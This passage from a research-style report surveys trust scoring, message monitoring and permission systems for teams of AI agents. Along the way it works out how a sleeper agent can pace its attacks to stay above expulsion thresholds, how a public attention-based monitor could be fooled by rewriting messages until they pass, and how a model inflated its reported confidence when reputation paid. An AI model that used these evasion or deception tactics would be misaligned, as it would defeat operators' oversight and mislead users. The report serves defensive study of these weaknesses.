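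DynaTrust decides whether an act is safe by checking every instruction one agent sends to another. A small language model, the "fast auditor", lets clearly harmless instructions through and refers the rest to a jury of trusted agents whose roles fit the subject. The jury uses the weights described earlier, trust times stated confidence. If an agent's trust falls below about 0.3, DynaTrust cuts its connections and replaces it with a replica that has the same role and abilities but none of the old agent's memory.

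DynaTrust's update rule has no forgetting factor, so old good acts count as much as recent ones. At a penalty of 10, an agent with 100 good acts can commit 23 bad ones and still have a score of 0.304, though one more brings it below 0.3. With 1,000 good acts, it can commit 233 before falling below 0.3. An agent that behaves well for ten times as long can therefore carry out about ten times as many attacks.

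Combining the penalty with a forgetting factor solves this problem. With a factor of 0.9, the system expels an agent after its third bad act in a row, no matter how long it behaved well before.

### How often an agent can misbehave for ever

An attacker that spreads out its bad acts can still survive the combined rule. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, work out where the score settles if an agent keeps behaving in the same way. If b is the share of its acts that are bad, the result is:

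long-run trust = (1 − b) / (1 − b + b × penalty)

The forgetting factor does not appear in this formula because it shrinks good and bad evidence alike. It affects how quickly the score settles, but not the value it settles at. In simulations by Nipu and colleagues, scores settled within 0.007 of the predicted values on average.

Setting long-run trust equal to the expulsion threshold, t, gives the highest rate of bad acts that an agent can sustain:

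highest rate = (1 − t) / (1 − t + t × penalty)

At a penalty of 10, the attacker could in theory misbehave in 18.9 percent of its acts if the threshold is 0.3, and in 9.1 percent if it is 0.5. In practice it needs a small margin above the threshold, because its score dips after every bad act. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, it could misbehave in one act out of seven, or 14.3 percent.

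A stricter rule lowers this rate but also removes honest agents. An agent that makes honest mistakes 10 percent of the time settles at a score of 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 expels it. Its average score stays above a threshold of 0.3, but a short memory makes the score fluctuate. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, three evenly spaced mistakes over nine reviews are enough to push the score below 0.3, and the agent will soon have such a run.

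The specialist that errs on only five changes in 1,000 is far below these limits. Even if the operator detected every attack, the specialist's trust would settle at 0.95. Expelling it at a threshold of 0.5 would take a penalty above 199, and at that penalty an honest agent that is right 99 percent of the time would settle at 0.33. No choice of penalty and threshold can expel the careful attacker and keep an honest agent that makes more mistakes, because the rule counts errors regardless of their cause.

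A heavy penalty also makes the score unsuitable for setting vote weights. The log-odds rule needs the actual probability that an agent is right, and a penalised score is lower than that. At a penalty of 10, every agent's weight falls by ln(10), or 2.30. The weight of the specialist with a reliability of 0.97 drops from 3.48 to 1.17. The weights of the generalists with 0.7 drop from 0.85 to −1.46, so their votes would count for the opposite side. An operator who wants to weight votes and expel agents needs an unpenalised score for the weights and a penalised one for expulsion.

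### Penalties that grow with each offence

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) look for a rule under which agents can't sustain any rate of misconduct. In their simulations, agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery, and could report one another for breaking the rules. Half the agents were bad, and many filed false reports to get competitors removed, so the system gave every agent a Beta score for the accuracy of its reports.

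When true and false reports counted equally, an agent could file two false reports for every true one and keep some influence indefinitely. Counting each false report three times lowered the score of an agent that filed equal numbers of both, but the score levelled off at 0.25. Ye and Steinhardt then made the penalty grow, so the second false report counted twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Under this rule, an agent's score keeps falling as long as it keeps filing false reports.

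In a comparison of five mechanisms across 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, the growing penalty came first or second in 11 combinations and beat equal counting in ten. A harsher mechanism, which removed any agent whose report a checker rejected, had the best result in several settings but did worse than chance in one, because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. The growing penalty avoids this because a false report reduces the reporter's influence but never removes the reporter from the system.

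Growing penalties would also reduce the number of bad acts that the specialist's past good behaviour can offset. If the penalty is 10 for the first bad act, 20 for the second, 30 for the third and so on, an agent with 100 good acts can commit six bad ones without its trust falling below 0.3, compared with 23 under a constant penalty of 10. After 1,000 good acts, it can commit 21, compared with 233.

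However, an operator that used this rule for expulsion would eventually expel every agent that ever makes mistakes. An agent with a 10 percent error rate would fall below 0.3 after about 40 reviews, and one with a 1 percent error rate after about 4,600, which is less than two days of work at Cloudflare's volume. The simulations by Ye and Steinhardt ran for only 15 rounds, too few for this slow decline to matter.

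### How DynaTrust performed

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents that included sleeper agents, using four frameworks and five language models. The tasks mixed ordinary programming problems with triggers from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, at a ratio of five to one.

The table's share of attacks stopped excludes those that the underlying model refused by itself. A false alarm is a harmless task that the defence flagged as malicious. The figures for the three partial versions are averages over all 20 combinations of framework and model.

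| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Expulsion after a single failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| Fast auditor alone | 7.0% | – | 1.3% |
| Jury alone | 40.5% | – | 14.9% |
| DynaTrust without trust history | 80.2% | – | 6.6% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The comparison with immediate expulsion is the strongest evidence for gradual scores. DynaTrust stopped almost as many attacks as immediate expulsion, and the team completed nearly as many tasks as it did with no defence. Immediate expulsion reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a fifth because it expelled agents for single mistakes.

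Without trust history, DynaTrust still stopped 80.2 percent of attacks. Adding the history raised this by about 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by about two thirds, so the history mainly helped by protecting honest agents from hasty judgments.

Li and colleagues also followed one team for 100 turns with 20 attacks. The sleeper agent's trust dropped at the attacks in turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. DynaTrust expelled the agent only at turn 69, when its trust reached 0.226. The attack rate of 20 percent is just above the 18.9 percent that an agent could sustain at a penalty of 10, so if the actual penalty was similar, the formula predicts a late expulsion. DynaTrust might never have expelled an agent that attacked slightly less often.

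The attacker's long stay may not have done much damage, because DynaTrust blocks the attacks it detects. The attacks that the auditor and jury miss are the dangerous ones. DynaTrust records them as safe acts, so a successful attack raises the attacker's trust score.

*DART* (2026), another reputation system for teams of language models, shows a similar delay. It faced three malicious agents that began attacking at about round 30. The first agent's score fell from 0.50 to 0.057 in two rounds, and the system removed it in round 32. The other two sometimes did honest work, and the system removed them only in rounds 41 and 50. The team's success rate dropped to 87.6 percent during the attack and returned to 99.8 percent afterwards.

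### Fresh starts and confident jurors

Because every agent in DynaTrust starts with full trust, even a newcomer can sit on a jury.

Replicas also regain trust very quickly. In the 100-turn test, the replacement had a trust score of about 0.95 from turn 70, one turn after the expulsion. This is harmless if the attacker corrupted only the old agent's memory, which the replica does not inherit. But if the fault lies in the model, in the role instructions or in a web page that the agent will visit again, the replica has the same fault and a clean record. Expulsion then has the same effect as whitewashing, and the attacker does not need a new identity. A low starting score would prevent this, with the same drawback as for other newcomers.

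The jury has a similar weakness because jurors report their own confidence. Suppose two honest jurors, each with a trust of 0.9, correctly judge an instruction to be harmful but are only 50 percent confident. Each has a weight of 0.45, for a total of 0.9. A compromised juror with a trust of 1.0 that claims complete confidence has a weight of 1.0, so it outvotes them both if the jury decides by weighted majority. Nipu and colleagues note that language models often report high confidence when they are wrong, so honest jurors can cause the same problem by accident.

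Jurors also rate how risky an instruction is. In Li and colleagues' example, a rating counts as a vote to block only if it exceeds 0.85, so if every juror rated an instruction at 0.8, the recorded risk would be zero. A compromised agent could exploit this by keeping its instructions ambiguous.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest, and that the votes take extra time and computing power.

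### A ceiling on any one agent's weight

Trust scores that fade and fall quickly help only after someone has detected a bad act. A ceiling on an agent's weight also limits the damage from the first attack, because the ceiling applies whatever the agent's record. The five-agent vote shows the arithmetic.

With a ceiling between 1.69 and 3.39, a specialist credited with a reliability of 0.97 can no longer decide alone and needs one generalist to agree with it. By the earlier figures, this lowers the team's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point if the specialist really is that reliable. If the specialist is compromised, the team answers 24 percent of the targeted questions correctly instead of none. A ceiling below 1.69 has the same effect as equal votes. It raises the 24 percent to 65 percent, but lowers accuracy with an honest specialist by about 6 percentage points.

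Whether a ceiling is worthwhile depends on how often the attacker targets a question. Suppose a compromised specialist is as good as an honest one except on the questions it targets, and all mistakes are equally harmful. The higher ceiling is then worthwhile if the attacker targets more than about 0.3 percent of the questions, and the lower one if it targets more than about 13 percent. In the example with five targeted changes in 1,000 (0.5 percent), the higher ceiling is therefore worthwhile. The lower one would be worthwhile only if approving a targeted flaw did at least 30 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which is plausible for a security hole that an attacker plans to use.

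The ceiling should depend on who is voting. If one generalist drops out, the other three have a combined weight of 2.54, and a fixed ceiling of 3 would let the specialist decide alone again. A better rule is that no agent may have as much weight as all the others together. The operator should also apply this rule to the combined weight of each provider's agents, since two agents from the same provider could each stay below the ceiling and together outvote everyone else.

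In a discussion, the equivalent is limiting how much attention each agent gives to any other. In the earlier model of six fully connected agents, a stubborn attacker controlled the average belief once its weight exceeded 0.444. A limit of 0.4 would hold its share to 48 percent, but would not restrain an attacker at the center of a star network.

The more reliable an honest specialist is, the more accuracy the team loses by imposing a ceiling. If the specialist's reliability is 0.99, requiring it to find one ally raises the team's error rate from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. A ceiling lowers accuracy even more, and protects the team least, when the generalists know little about the subject, which is when the team most needs a specialist. If each generalist is right only 55 percent of the time, their combined weight is 0.80, and a ceiling has no effect unless it is below that. Such a ceiling lowers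 the team's accuracy with an honest 0.97 specialist by 3.7 percentage points, yet a team with a compromised one is still wrong on 91 percent of the targeted questions. If the generalists are only guessing, their votes have no weight and the specialist decides alone under any ceiling.

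## The case for checking messages and limiting permissions, whoever the sender is

Capping the specialist's weight can't protect a team whose other members know nothing about its subject. Some designers therefore stop looking for the right weight. They argue that one program should check the content of every message and another should decide what each agent may do, regardless of any agent's reputation.

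The specialist that errs on five changes in 1,000 keeps an excellent record, and so a high trust score, but if every message were checked, each of its five false reports would still have to pass. DynaTrust also checks every instruction between agents, but its jurors' votes depend on their trust scores.

### Judging a message by a model's attention

When a language model processes a text, it calculates attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier word. Each layer of the model has many "heads" that calculate these weights separately. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that untrustworthy messages receive more attention than trustworthy ones, and that different faults activate different heads.

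Their method, A-Trust, looks for six faults: false facts, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. To train it, they assembled more than 20,000 messages. Each untrustworthy message had exactly one of these faults.

The attention weights come from a monitor, which is a separate Llama 3.1 8B model, so the method does not need access to the agent that receives the message. It scores each message in four steps:

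1. The monitor reads the task, the earlier messages and the new message.
2. A program measures how much attention each head pays to the new message, averaged over its words and over the model's layers. This gives 32 numbers, one for each head.
3. Six simple statistical models turn these numbers into six probabilities, one for each fault.
4. If any probability exceeds the threshold for its fault, the system withholds the message. The thresholds range from 0.35 for bias to 0.95 for unclear wording.

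The system also records how often it flags each agent's messages. In one experiment, it removed an agent once it had flagged more than 80 percent of that agent's messages over the last 20 questions.

### How well the monitor worked

He and colleagues tested the system on teams of four or six Llama 3.1 8B agents that answered questions in physics, maths, programming and general reasoning. One attack rewrote messages in transit so that the team would refuse the task. The other three planted errors or misinformation. The researchers compared A-Trust with two simpler methods. One measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a message, and the other asked a model to rate the message for each fault.

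| Method | Malicious messages detected | Messages flagged without an attack | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | 77–90% | 7–10% | 0.41 seconds |
| Perplexity | 43–65% | 2–6% | 0.05 seconds |
| Asking for ratings | 50–68% | 4–10% | 11.71 seconds |

The monitor still caught most malicious messages when most of the team was compromised. In fully connected teams, it detected 80 to 90 percent of them with one compromised agent and 75 to 84 percent with three, but its false alarm rate rose to about 15 percent. In a separate test with GPT-4o agents, the same small monitor detected 79 to 89 percent, so a weaker model can usefully check messages from a stronger one.

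Filtering messages with A-Trust reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a fully connected team answering physics questions, one attack raised the error rate from 39.6 to 74.5 percent. A-Trust lowered this to 49.1 percent, preventing almost three quarters of the added errors. Another attack, which made teams refuse tasks, succeeded on 94.6 percent of questions without the defence and 23.5 percent with it.

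The agent records identified every compromised agent and never removed an honest one in tests without an attack. But these attackers misbehaved persistently. If the monitor flags 85 percent of an agent's false messages and 8 percent of its sound ones, about 94 percent of the agent's messages would have to be false for the flagged share to average 80 percent. An agent that lies half the time would normally stay in the team. He and colleagues expect the records to expose an agent that behaves well at first and attacks later, but they did not test this.

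### False claims that look true

A-Trust is weakest at checking facts. With a single threshold, it wrongly flagged 33 percent of messages that contained no false facts, compared with false-alarm rates of 2 to 10 percent for the other faults. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which looks the claim up with Google. A search can settle a public fact, such as whether a politician is alive, but not whether an unpublished change to a company's software contains a security flaw.

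To get a flawed change approved, a compromised security specialist only has to report "no flaws found". That message is relevant, clear and free of contradictions, so the monitor would have to review the code to discover that it is false. He et al. accept that subtle malicious messages are harder to detect, but argue that they usually have little effect. That argument fails when a specialist's one-line report decides whether a change goes ahead.

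None of the attacks in the tests tried to evade the monitor. He and colleagues consider evasion unrealistic because an attacker would need access to the monitor's scores. But they used a publicly available model and released their code and training data, so an attacker could build a similar monitor and rewrite a false message until it passed. An operator could make this harder by training its own version.

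The operator needs to be able to read the monitor's attention weights, which rules out models available only through a company's online service. Some agents exchange internal states as well as text, and those states can hide tampering from anyone who reads only the messages.

### Trust and the release of secrets

Even if some false messages always get through, the operator can limit what an attacker gains when another agent believes them. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* measured one possible gain, access to secrets. Its experiments paired a custodian that held sensitive information with a seeker that asked for help. In one scenario, the custodian manages a gold warehouse and knows its password. The warehouse catches fire, and an employee asks for the password to help move the gold.

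The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. At 0.1, the prompt told the custodian that it did not trust the seeker at all, and at 0.9 that it trusted the seeker very much. Across 19 scenarios and 1,488 conversations, the researchers measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the final output revealed more than the task required. The strictest version of this measure counts any sensitive information as a leak.

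| Custodian's model | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At trust 0.5 | At trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

All four models leaked more as trust increased, so an attacker could use an inflated reputation to obtain passwords or private data, even in a team that never votes. With DeepSeek in AutoGen, a different framework for running the agents, the leak rate was 0.38 even at the lowest trust level.

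*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also claims that trust made the agents more successful, reporting that Llama-3-8B's task success rose from 0.22 or below to 0.71. But these figures are identical to the model's over-exposure rates and come from the same graph. In many scenarios, the seeker's task is to obtain the secret, so a leak and a success can be the same event. The experiments therefore show that trust increases leakage, but they do not separately measure how much useful work a team loses when its agents trust one another less.

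The fire example also shows why the measure is hard to interpret. Giving a trusted employee the password may be the right decision when the warehouse is burning, but the strict measure counts it as a leak.

The researchers tried two defences. One splits a secret among several custodians so that no single agent can reveal it all. At the highest trust level, this reduced over-exposure from 0.71 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.50 to 0.39 for DeepSeek. The other adds a guardian agent that checks the custodian's replies before the custodian sends them. This reduced the rates to 0.36 for Llama-3-8B and 0.40 for DeepSeek. With either defence, more than a third of the conversations still leaked something.

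### Permissions that a message cannot change

A guardian agent is a language model, and an attacker may be able to persuade it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead places an ordinary program between the agents and their tools. Before an agent can send an email or make a payment, the program checks the request against rules the operator wrote in advance. If the request passes, the agent receives a digital token that permits one kind of action for a short time and a limited number of uses.

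The program also checks where important details came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent reads an untrusted document with instructions to send the money to an attacker. Payments are allowed, but the program refuses this one because the attacker's account appears only in that document. It doesn't need to judge whether the document is persuasive.

An agent can pass some of its permissions to another agent, but no more than it has. An agent that receives only a message gains no new permissions. In the basic Trail of Bits demonstration, a second agent ran harmful code because a teammate sent it. Rules like these could have blocked the code even though the second agent believed the message.

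Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in settings such as banking and travel. With GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that got the agent to do what the attacker wanted fell from 33.2 percent to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed when there was no attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 45.6 to 5.1 percent and task completion fell by 3.1 points. The results come from single runs and depend on rules that the researchers wrote for each setting before the tests.

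The goal of some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o was only to get a false answer in text, and a program that guards tools does not inspect text answers. The software team has the same weakness. Strict permissions can stop the security specialist from reading passwords or changing code, but not from reporting that a dangerous change is safe.

Writing rules by hand becomes difficult in a company with thousands of possible actions. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) derives the permissions from the user's request. If a user asks for a project leader's salary, a small model searches the list of permissions and selects the ones needed to answer, such as reading project and staff records. No agent can then delete the project, even if it misunderstands the request.

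The design by Veski and colleagues removed 99.5 percent of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have if they were given all of the user's. It retrieved the right set for about 90 percent of requests, so some legitimate tasks would probably fail for lack of a permission. The design assumes that an agent's reasoning may go wrong but that its code is not malicious. It therefore protects better against an agent misled by a web page than against one whose provider has tampered with it.

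### Trust-Gated Capability Control

An operator may still want to give reliable agents more permissions than unreliable ones. Nipu and colleagues propose a way to do this without letting one inflated score unlock everything. Their Trust-Gated Capability Control keeps five scores for each agent:

- Epistemic trust measures whether its claims are right and its confidence is justified.
- Behavioural trust measures whether its conduct fits the team's goals.
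- Role trust measures whether it keeps to its assigned role.
- Social trust measures whether it is accountable to the other agents.
- Institutional trust measures whether it complies with the organisation's rules.

Each is a Beta score with a forgetting factor and an extra penalty for failures. After every interaction, a program updates the scores and takes four steps.

**Step 1: discount scores that depend on a weak one.** Good behaviour is worth less if the agent's claims are usually wrong. For each earlier score on which a later one depends, the program multiplies the later score by:

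1 − coupling × (1 − earlier score)

The coupling is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strong the dependence is. With a coupling of 0.8, an epistemic score of 0.2 reduces a behavioural score of 0.9 to 0.32.

**Step 2: set the weights.** The program gives more weight to the kinds of trust that caused the most recent failures.

**Step 3: combine the scores.** The formula is a form of average that stays close to the lowest score:

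combined trust = (sum of weight × discounted score^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p is negative, and the simulation used −6. Suppose the weights are equal and, after any discounts, four scores are 0.9 and one is 0.2. Raising 0.9 to the power of −6 gives 1.9, while raising 0.2 gives 15,625, so the low score dominates the sum. Combined trust is 0.26, compared with an ordinary average of 0.76. If the four high scores rise to 1.0, the ordinary average increases to 0.84 but combined trust stays at 0.26, so an attacker gains almost nothing by improving scores that are already high.

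**Step 4: grant or withdraw permissions.** Each permission has a minimum combined score and can also have minimums for particular kinds of trust. The agent gets the permission only if it meets every minimum, and loses it as soon as it falls below any of them.

The separate minimums matter because step 2 can give the weak score very little weight. If a score of 0.3 has a weight of 0.01 and the other scores are 0.9, combined trust is 0.63, which would be enough for a permission with a combined threshold of 0.55.

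Nipu and colleagues tested the method in a numerical simulation of one agent, without running a language model. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90 percent of every kind of check. It then passed only 30 percent of the epistemic checks but still passed 93 percent of the behavioural ones. Over 400 runs, the method withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. A rule based only on behavioural checks would never have withdrawn it.

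Such a fast response may penalize honest agents. With the simulation's settings, three failed checks in a row would lower the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to 0.64. Combined trust must therefore already have been close to the threshold of 0.55 to fall below it so quickly. An honest agent that failed a few checks by chance could then lose its permission, and Nipu and colleagues do not report how often this would happen.

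The proof that an attacker can't escalate its permissions also assumes that one of the five scores falls, so someone must be able to tell that the agent's claims have become unreliable. The specialist that errs on five changes in 1,000 would keep a high epistemic score, and therefore its permissions, even if the operator caught every error.

### The cost of checking everything

The simplest checks take little time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that each step of their permission check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Reading messages takes longer but is still manageable. At Cloudflare's volume of 78,611 full reviews a month, with up to seven reports each, a monitor as fast as A-Trust would need at most about 63 hours of processing. Asking a model for ratings would take up to 1,790 hours, too much for two machines to finish in a month.

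Repeating a specialist's work to check its conclusion is expensive, so one option is to do it only where an error matters most. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compared ways of checking agents that fix software problems. Checking agents as they finished a task covered 4 percent of their steps, and they solved 76.6 percent of the problems at 1.29 times the usual cost. Checking every fifth step covered 21 percent of steps, and the agents solved 75.0 percent. The difference in success is small, but checking at the end of a task took about a fifth as many checks.

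Another reply is to make the checks unpredictable. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an agent has to support a proposed action with separate claims, and the receiver checks a random selection. If the receiver audits half of all messages and checks three of ten claim types each time, any one type has a 15 percent chance of being checked. These are quick checks of format and consistency, so a false claim that fits the rest of the message can still pass.

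### Checking according to the stakes

The operator can also decide what to check by comparing the resources a check uses with the harm it might prevent. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that rely on stored memories, and it applies equally to messages. The agent can act on a claim, refuse to act, or check it first.

Suppose a claim has a 5 percent chance of being false, and the checker is right 90 percent of the time. Count refusing to act as a loss of 1 unit and running a check as a loss of 0.1. Checking is worthwhile if acting on a false claim would lose between about 5 and 152 units. The agent should act without checking if the loss would be smaller, and refuse without checking if it would be larger. It should refuse in the second case because a claim that passes still has a 0.6 percent chance of being false, which is too much risk to justify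 the check.

This method becomes vulnerable to trust inflation again if the operator bases the 5 percent estimate on the sender's record. Suppose an inflated reputation lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent. The agent would then check only when a false claim could cause a loss of about 223 units or more, and a compromised specialist could get many harmful claims through unchecked. To keep checks independent of reputation, the operator has to use the same estimate for every sender, which means checking honest specialists more often than their records justify.

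### Questions that only the specialist can answer

For an important, irreversible action, the operator can require a second source. In the example above, if a second independent check also passes, the chance that the claim is false falls from 0.6 to 0.06 percent. The agent can then justify acting when the stakes are about nine times as high.

The second source has to be independent. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of flaws and their errors are unrelated, 1 percent of flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 10 percent still get past both, and the second check adds nothing. *VStress* (2026) therefore measures how far checkers' errors overlap and uses the result to decide which checks are worth running.

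An attacker may also control more than one source. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes three levels of verification: an automatic comparison of outputs, three agents that do the same work and decide by majority, and a human judge. Two colluding agents can defeat the majority vote. Using different models from different providers makes shared errors and collusion less likely, though the operator then has to pay more than one provider.

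In the software team, the other reviewers can't serve as the second source because they know too little about security. The operator would need a second security specialist and a rule that both must approve any change to sensitive code. If the first specialist is compromised and the second is right 97 percent of the time, a targeted flaw gets through in 3 percent of cases instead of all of them. If both are honest and equally reliable, and their errors are unrelated, they wrongly hold up 5.9 percent of safe changes, compared with 3 percent for one specialist. A compromised specialist could also block any change, but people would notice that.

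When there is no second expert, the operator can ask a person to decide, or can make the action easier to undo, for example by releasing a change to a few users first. A trial release works well for faults that show up quickly, but it may not reveal a hidden security flaw that causes no trouble until the attacker uses it.

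## Whether a good record predicts an agent's next action

Weighting agents by their records makes sense only if past accuracy helps predict whether the next decision will be right. Designers who check every message regardless of the sender doubt that it does, at least for an agent that an attacker controls. Whether it does depends on what causes the agent's errors.

An honest agent makes mistakes when a task is beyond its abilities, so its past error rate predicts its future one as long as the next changes resemble the past ones. A compromised agent's past error rate reflects only how often the attacker had a reason to attack, and the next change may be the first one the attacker cares about.

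A good record may not help the operator tell a compromised specialist from an honest one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker controls the security specialist, which has completed 100 reviews without a mistake. If a compromised specialist would have performed exactly like an honest one so far, the chance is still 1 percent. But the attacker may be running a stronger model that never errs by accident. In that case, if honest specialists are right 97 percent of the time, only 4.8 percent of them would complete 100 reviews without a mistake, and the chance that this one is compromised rises to 17.5 percent.

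An agent has to do good work most of the time to earn a good record, which limits the harm it can do. How much harm it can still do depends on the stakes of each decision, how soon the team learns the result, and whether the attacker can adjust its plan along the way.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser therefore has a reason to behave like a loyal one, until it gains more by cashing in its reputation than by keeping it. In plain terms, it deceives when:

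gain from deceiving now > expected gain from staying trusted

As an example, with numbers that are not Sobel's, suppose a hidden flaw is worth 1 unit to the attacker in an ordinary change and 100 units in a major release. One review in 100 concerns a major release. The team discovers any deception afterwards and never trusts the specialist again. After each review, there is also a 1 percent chance that the operator replaces the specialist for an unrelated reason.

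A major release and a replacement are then about equally likely to come first, so waiting for the release is worth about 50 units to the specialist. Deceiving the team about an ordinary change would gain it only 1 unit. It therefore gives honest advice on ordinary changes and deceives the team at the first major release, with no warning in its earlier record.

Limiting the stakes removes the reason to wait. If the largest flaw were worth only 2 units, waiting would be worth about 1 unit, no more than the attacker could get immediately. The attacker would strike early, do little damage and lose the team's trust. An operator can limit the stakes by splitting up large changes or releasing them to a few users first. This works only if the team discovers the deception. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the team's trust and can deceive it at every opportunity.

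The condition also assumes that the attacker values being trusted later. An attacker that wants one particular flaw in the product no longer needs the specialist's reputation once the flaw is in, so the risk of losing that reputation won't deter it.

People in a new relationship often start with small stakes for a similar reason. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analysed repeated communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests may conflict, and found that the stakes rise over time if the potential conflict is large. In their model, the receiver privately knows how far the interests conflict, so the result does not carry over directly to an adviser of unknown loyalty. Starting small limits what a hostile newcomer can do at first, but if the operator raises the stakes only because nothing has gone wrong, a patient attacker has the incentive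 to wait that Sobel described.

People sometimes earn trust by telling the truth and then lie when it matters most, and this works on other people. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants sent and received messages over several periods, one of which counted for more than the others. In several variants, hostile senders used this tactic about 25 percent of the time, telling the truth until the key period and then lying. It had a higher expected payoff than the other strategies observed. Most receivers showed no special caution in the key period if the sender had not lied before. Fully rational players would have behaved differently, and the best explanation for the results was that three quarters of the participants reasoned only coarsely about the other side's strategy.

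### When a better reputation makes an agent less honest

An agent can also exploit its reputation for profit rather than sabotage. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The user can instead do the task herself, which always succeeds but costs her more than the fee. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports either high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees over two rounds.

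The main result is that the game has no equilibrium in which a strategic agent reports honestly. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on hard tasks without harming its reputation for honesty, so it would have no reason to keep reporting honestly.

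How much the agent exaggerates depends on its reputation. Suppose the user delegates only after a confident report. If her trust is high enough to survive a failure, a strategic agent claims high confidence on every task. If one failure would lose her trust, the agent weighs the current fee against the next one. For example, an agent that succeeds at only 15 percent of hard tasks has an 85 percent chance of losing the next fee if it bluffs by claiming high confidence on one. It bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 0.85 times the next one, and otherwise on only some of them.

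In that second case, the agent bluffs on a larger share of hard tasks when the user has more confidence in its honesty or ability. Trust inflation can therefore lower an agent's reliability as well as overstate it, because an agent that can keep the user's trust after a failure has less reason to report its confidence truthfully.

Feedback is incomplete in this game because the user sees the result only if she delegates the task. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that the user does the work and the agent's record shows no failure. In the software team, a specialist could refer difficult changes to others and build its record on easier ones. An operator could counter this by assigning the specialist a random sample of tasks regardless of its stated confidence.

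Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role. They gave the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not result from misjudging its own ability. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones. It still bluffed less than the theory predicts. The model bluffed on 72 percent of the hard tasks in cases where an ideal strategic agent would have bluffed on all of them. It underestimated both how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

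In a second test, the model answered real maths questions and had to estimate its own accuracy. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2 percent and its accuracy 72.6 percent, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. The game's incentives doubled the gap to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 86.8 percent of the time outside the game and 74.0 percent inside it. An operator that measured the model's calibration before deployment would therefore have overestimated its calibration once confident reports brought in work.

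Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the model's reports in the first test would lose 68 percent of what she could gain from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent decided what to report, 71 percent of that loss would remain, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

### Learning whom to trust from results

Two rounds give a user little chance to learn. Over many rounds, a program can shift weight between agents as results come in, and a well-known method for doing this is the multiplicative weights algorithm. It combines the answers of several advisers, which the literature calls experts, as follows:

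1. All experts start with the same weight.
2. In each round, the program takes a weighted average of their answers.
3. The program learns the correct answer and multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a number below 1, such as 0.5.

The program's loss in a round is the share of the total weight on the wrong answer. If experts with 30 percent of the weight are wrong, the loss is 0.3. This is also the probability of an error if the program follows one expert picked at random in proportion to the weights. Unlike the log-odds rule, the method does not need an estimate of any expert's reliability.

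Its appeal is a guarantee about the best expert, meaning the one that turns out to have made the fewest mistakes over the whole period. If the program sets the penalties properly, its total loss will not be much higher than that expert's. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, use this version of the guarantee for two experts and N rounds:

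total loss ≤ best expert's loss + 2 × √(N × ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8)

The extra loss is at most 38 after 1,000 rounds, or 3.8 percent per round. After 10,000 rounds it is at most 118, or 1.2 percent per round, and the percentage keeps falling towards zero with more rounds. The guarantee holds however the experts choose their answers, even if one of them works for an attacker. If the team has at least one good expert, the operator doesn't need to know which one it is.

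### An attacker that reacts to its own weight

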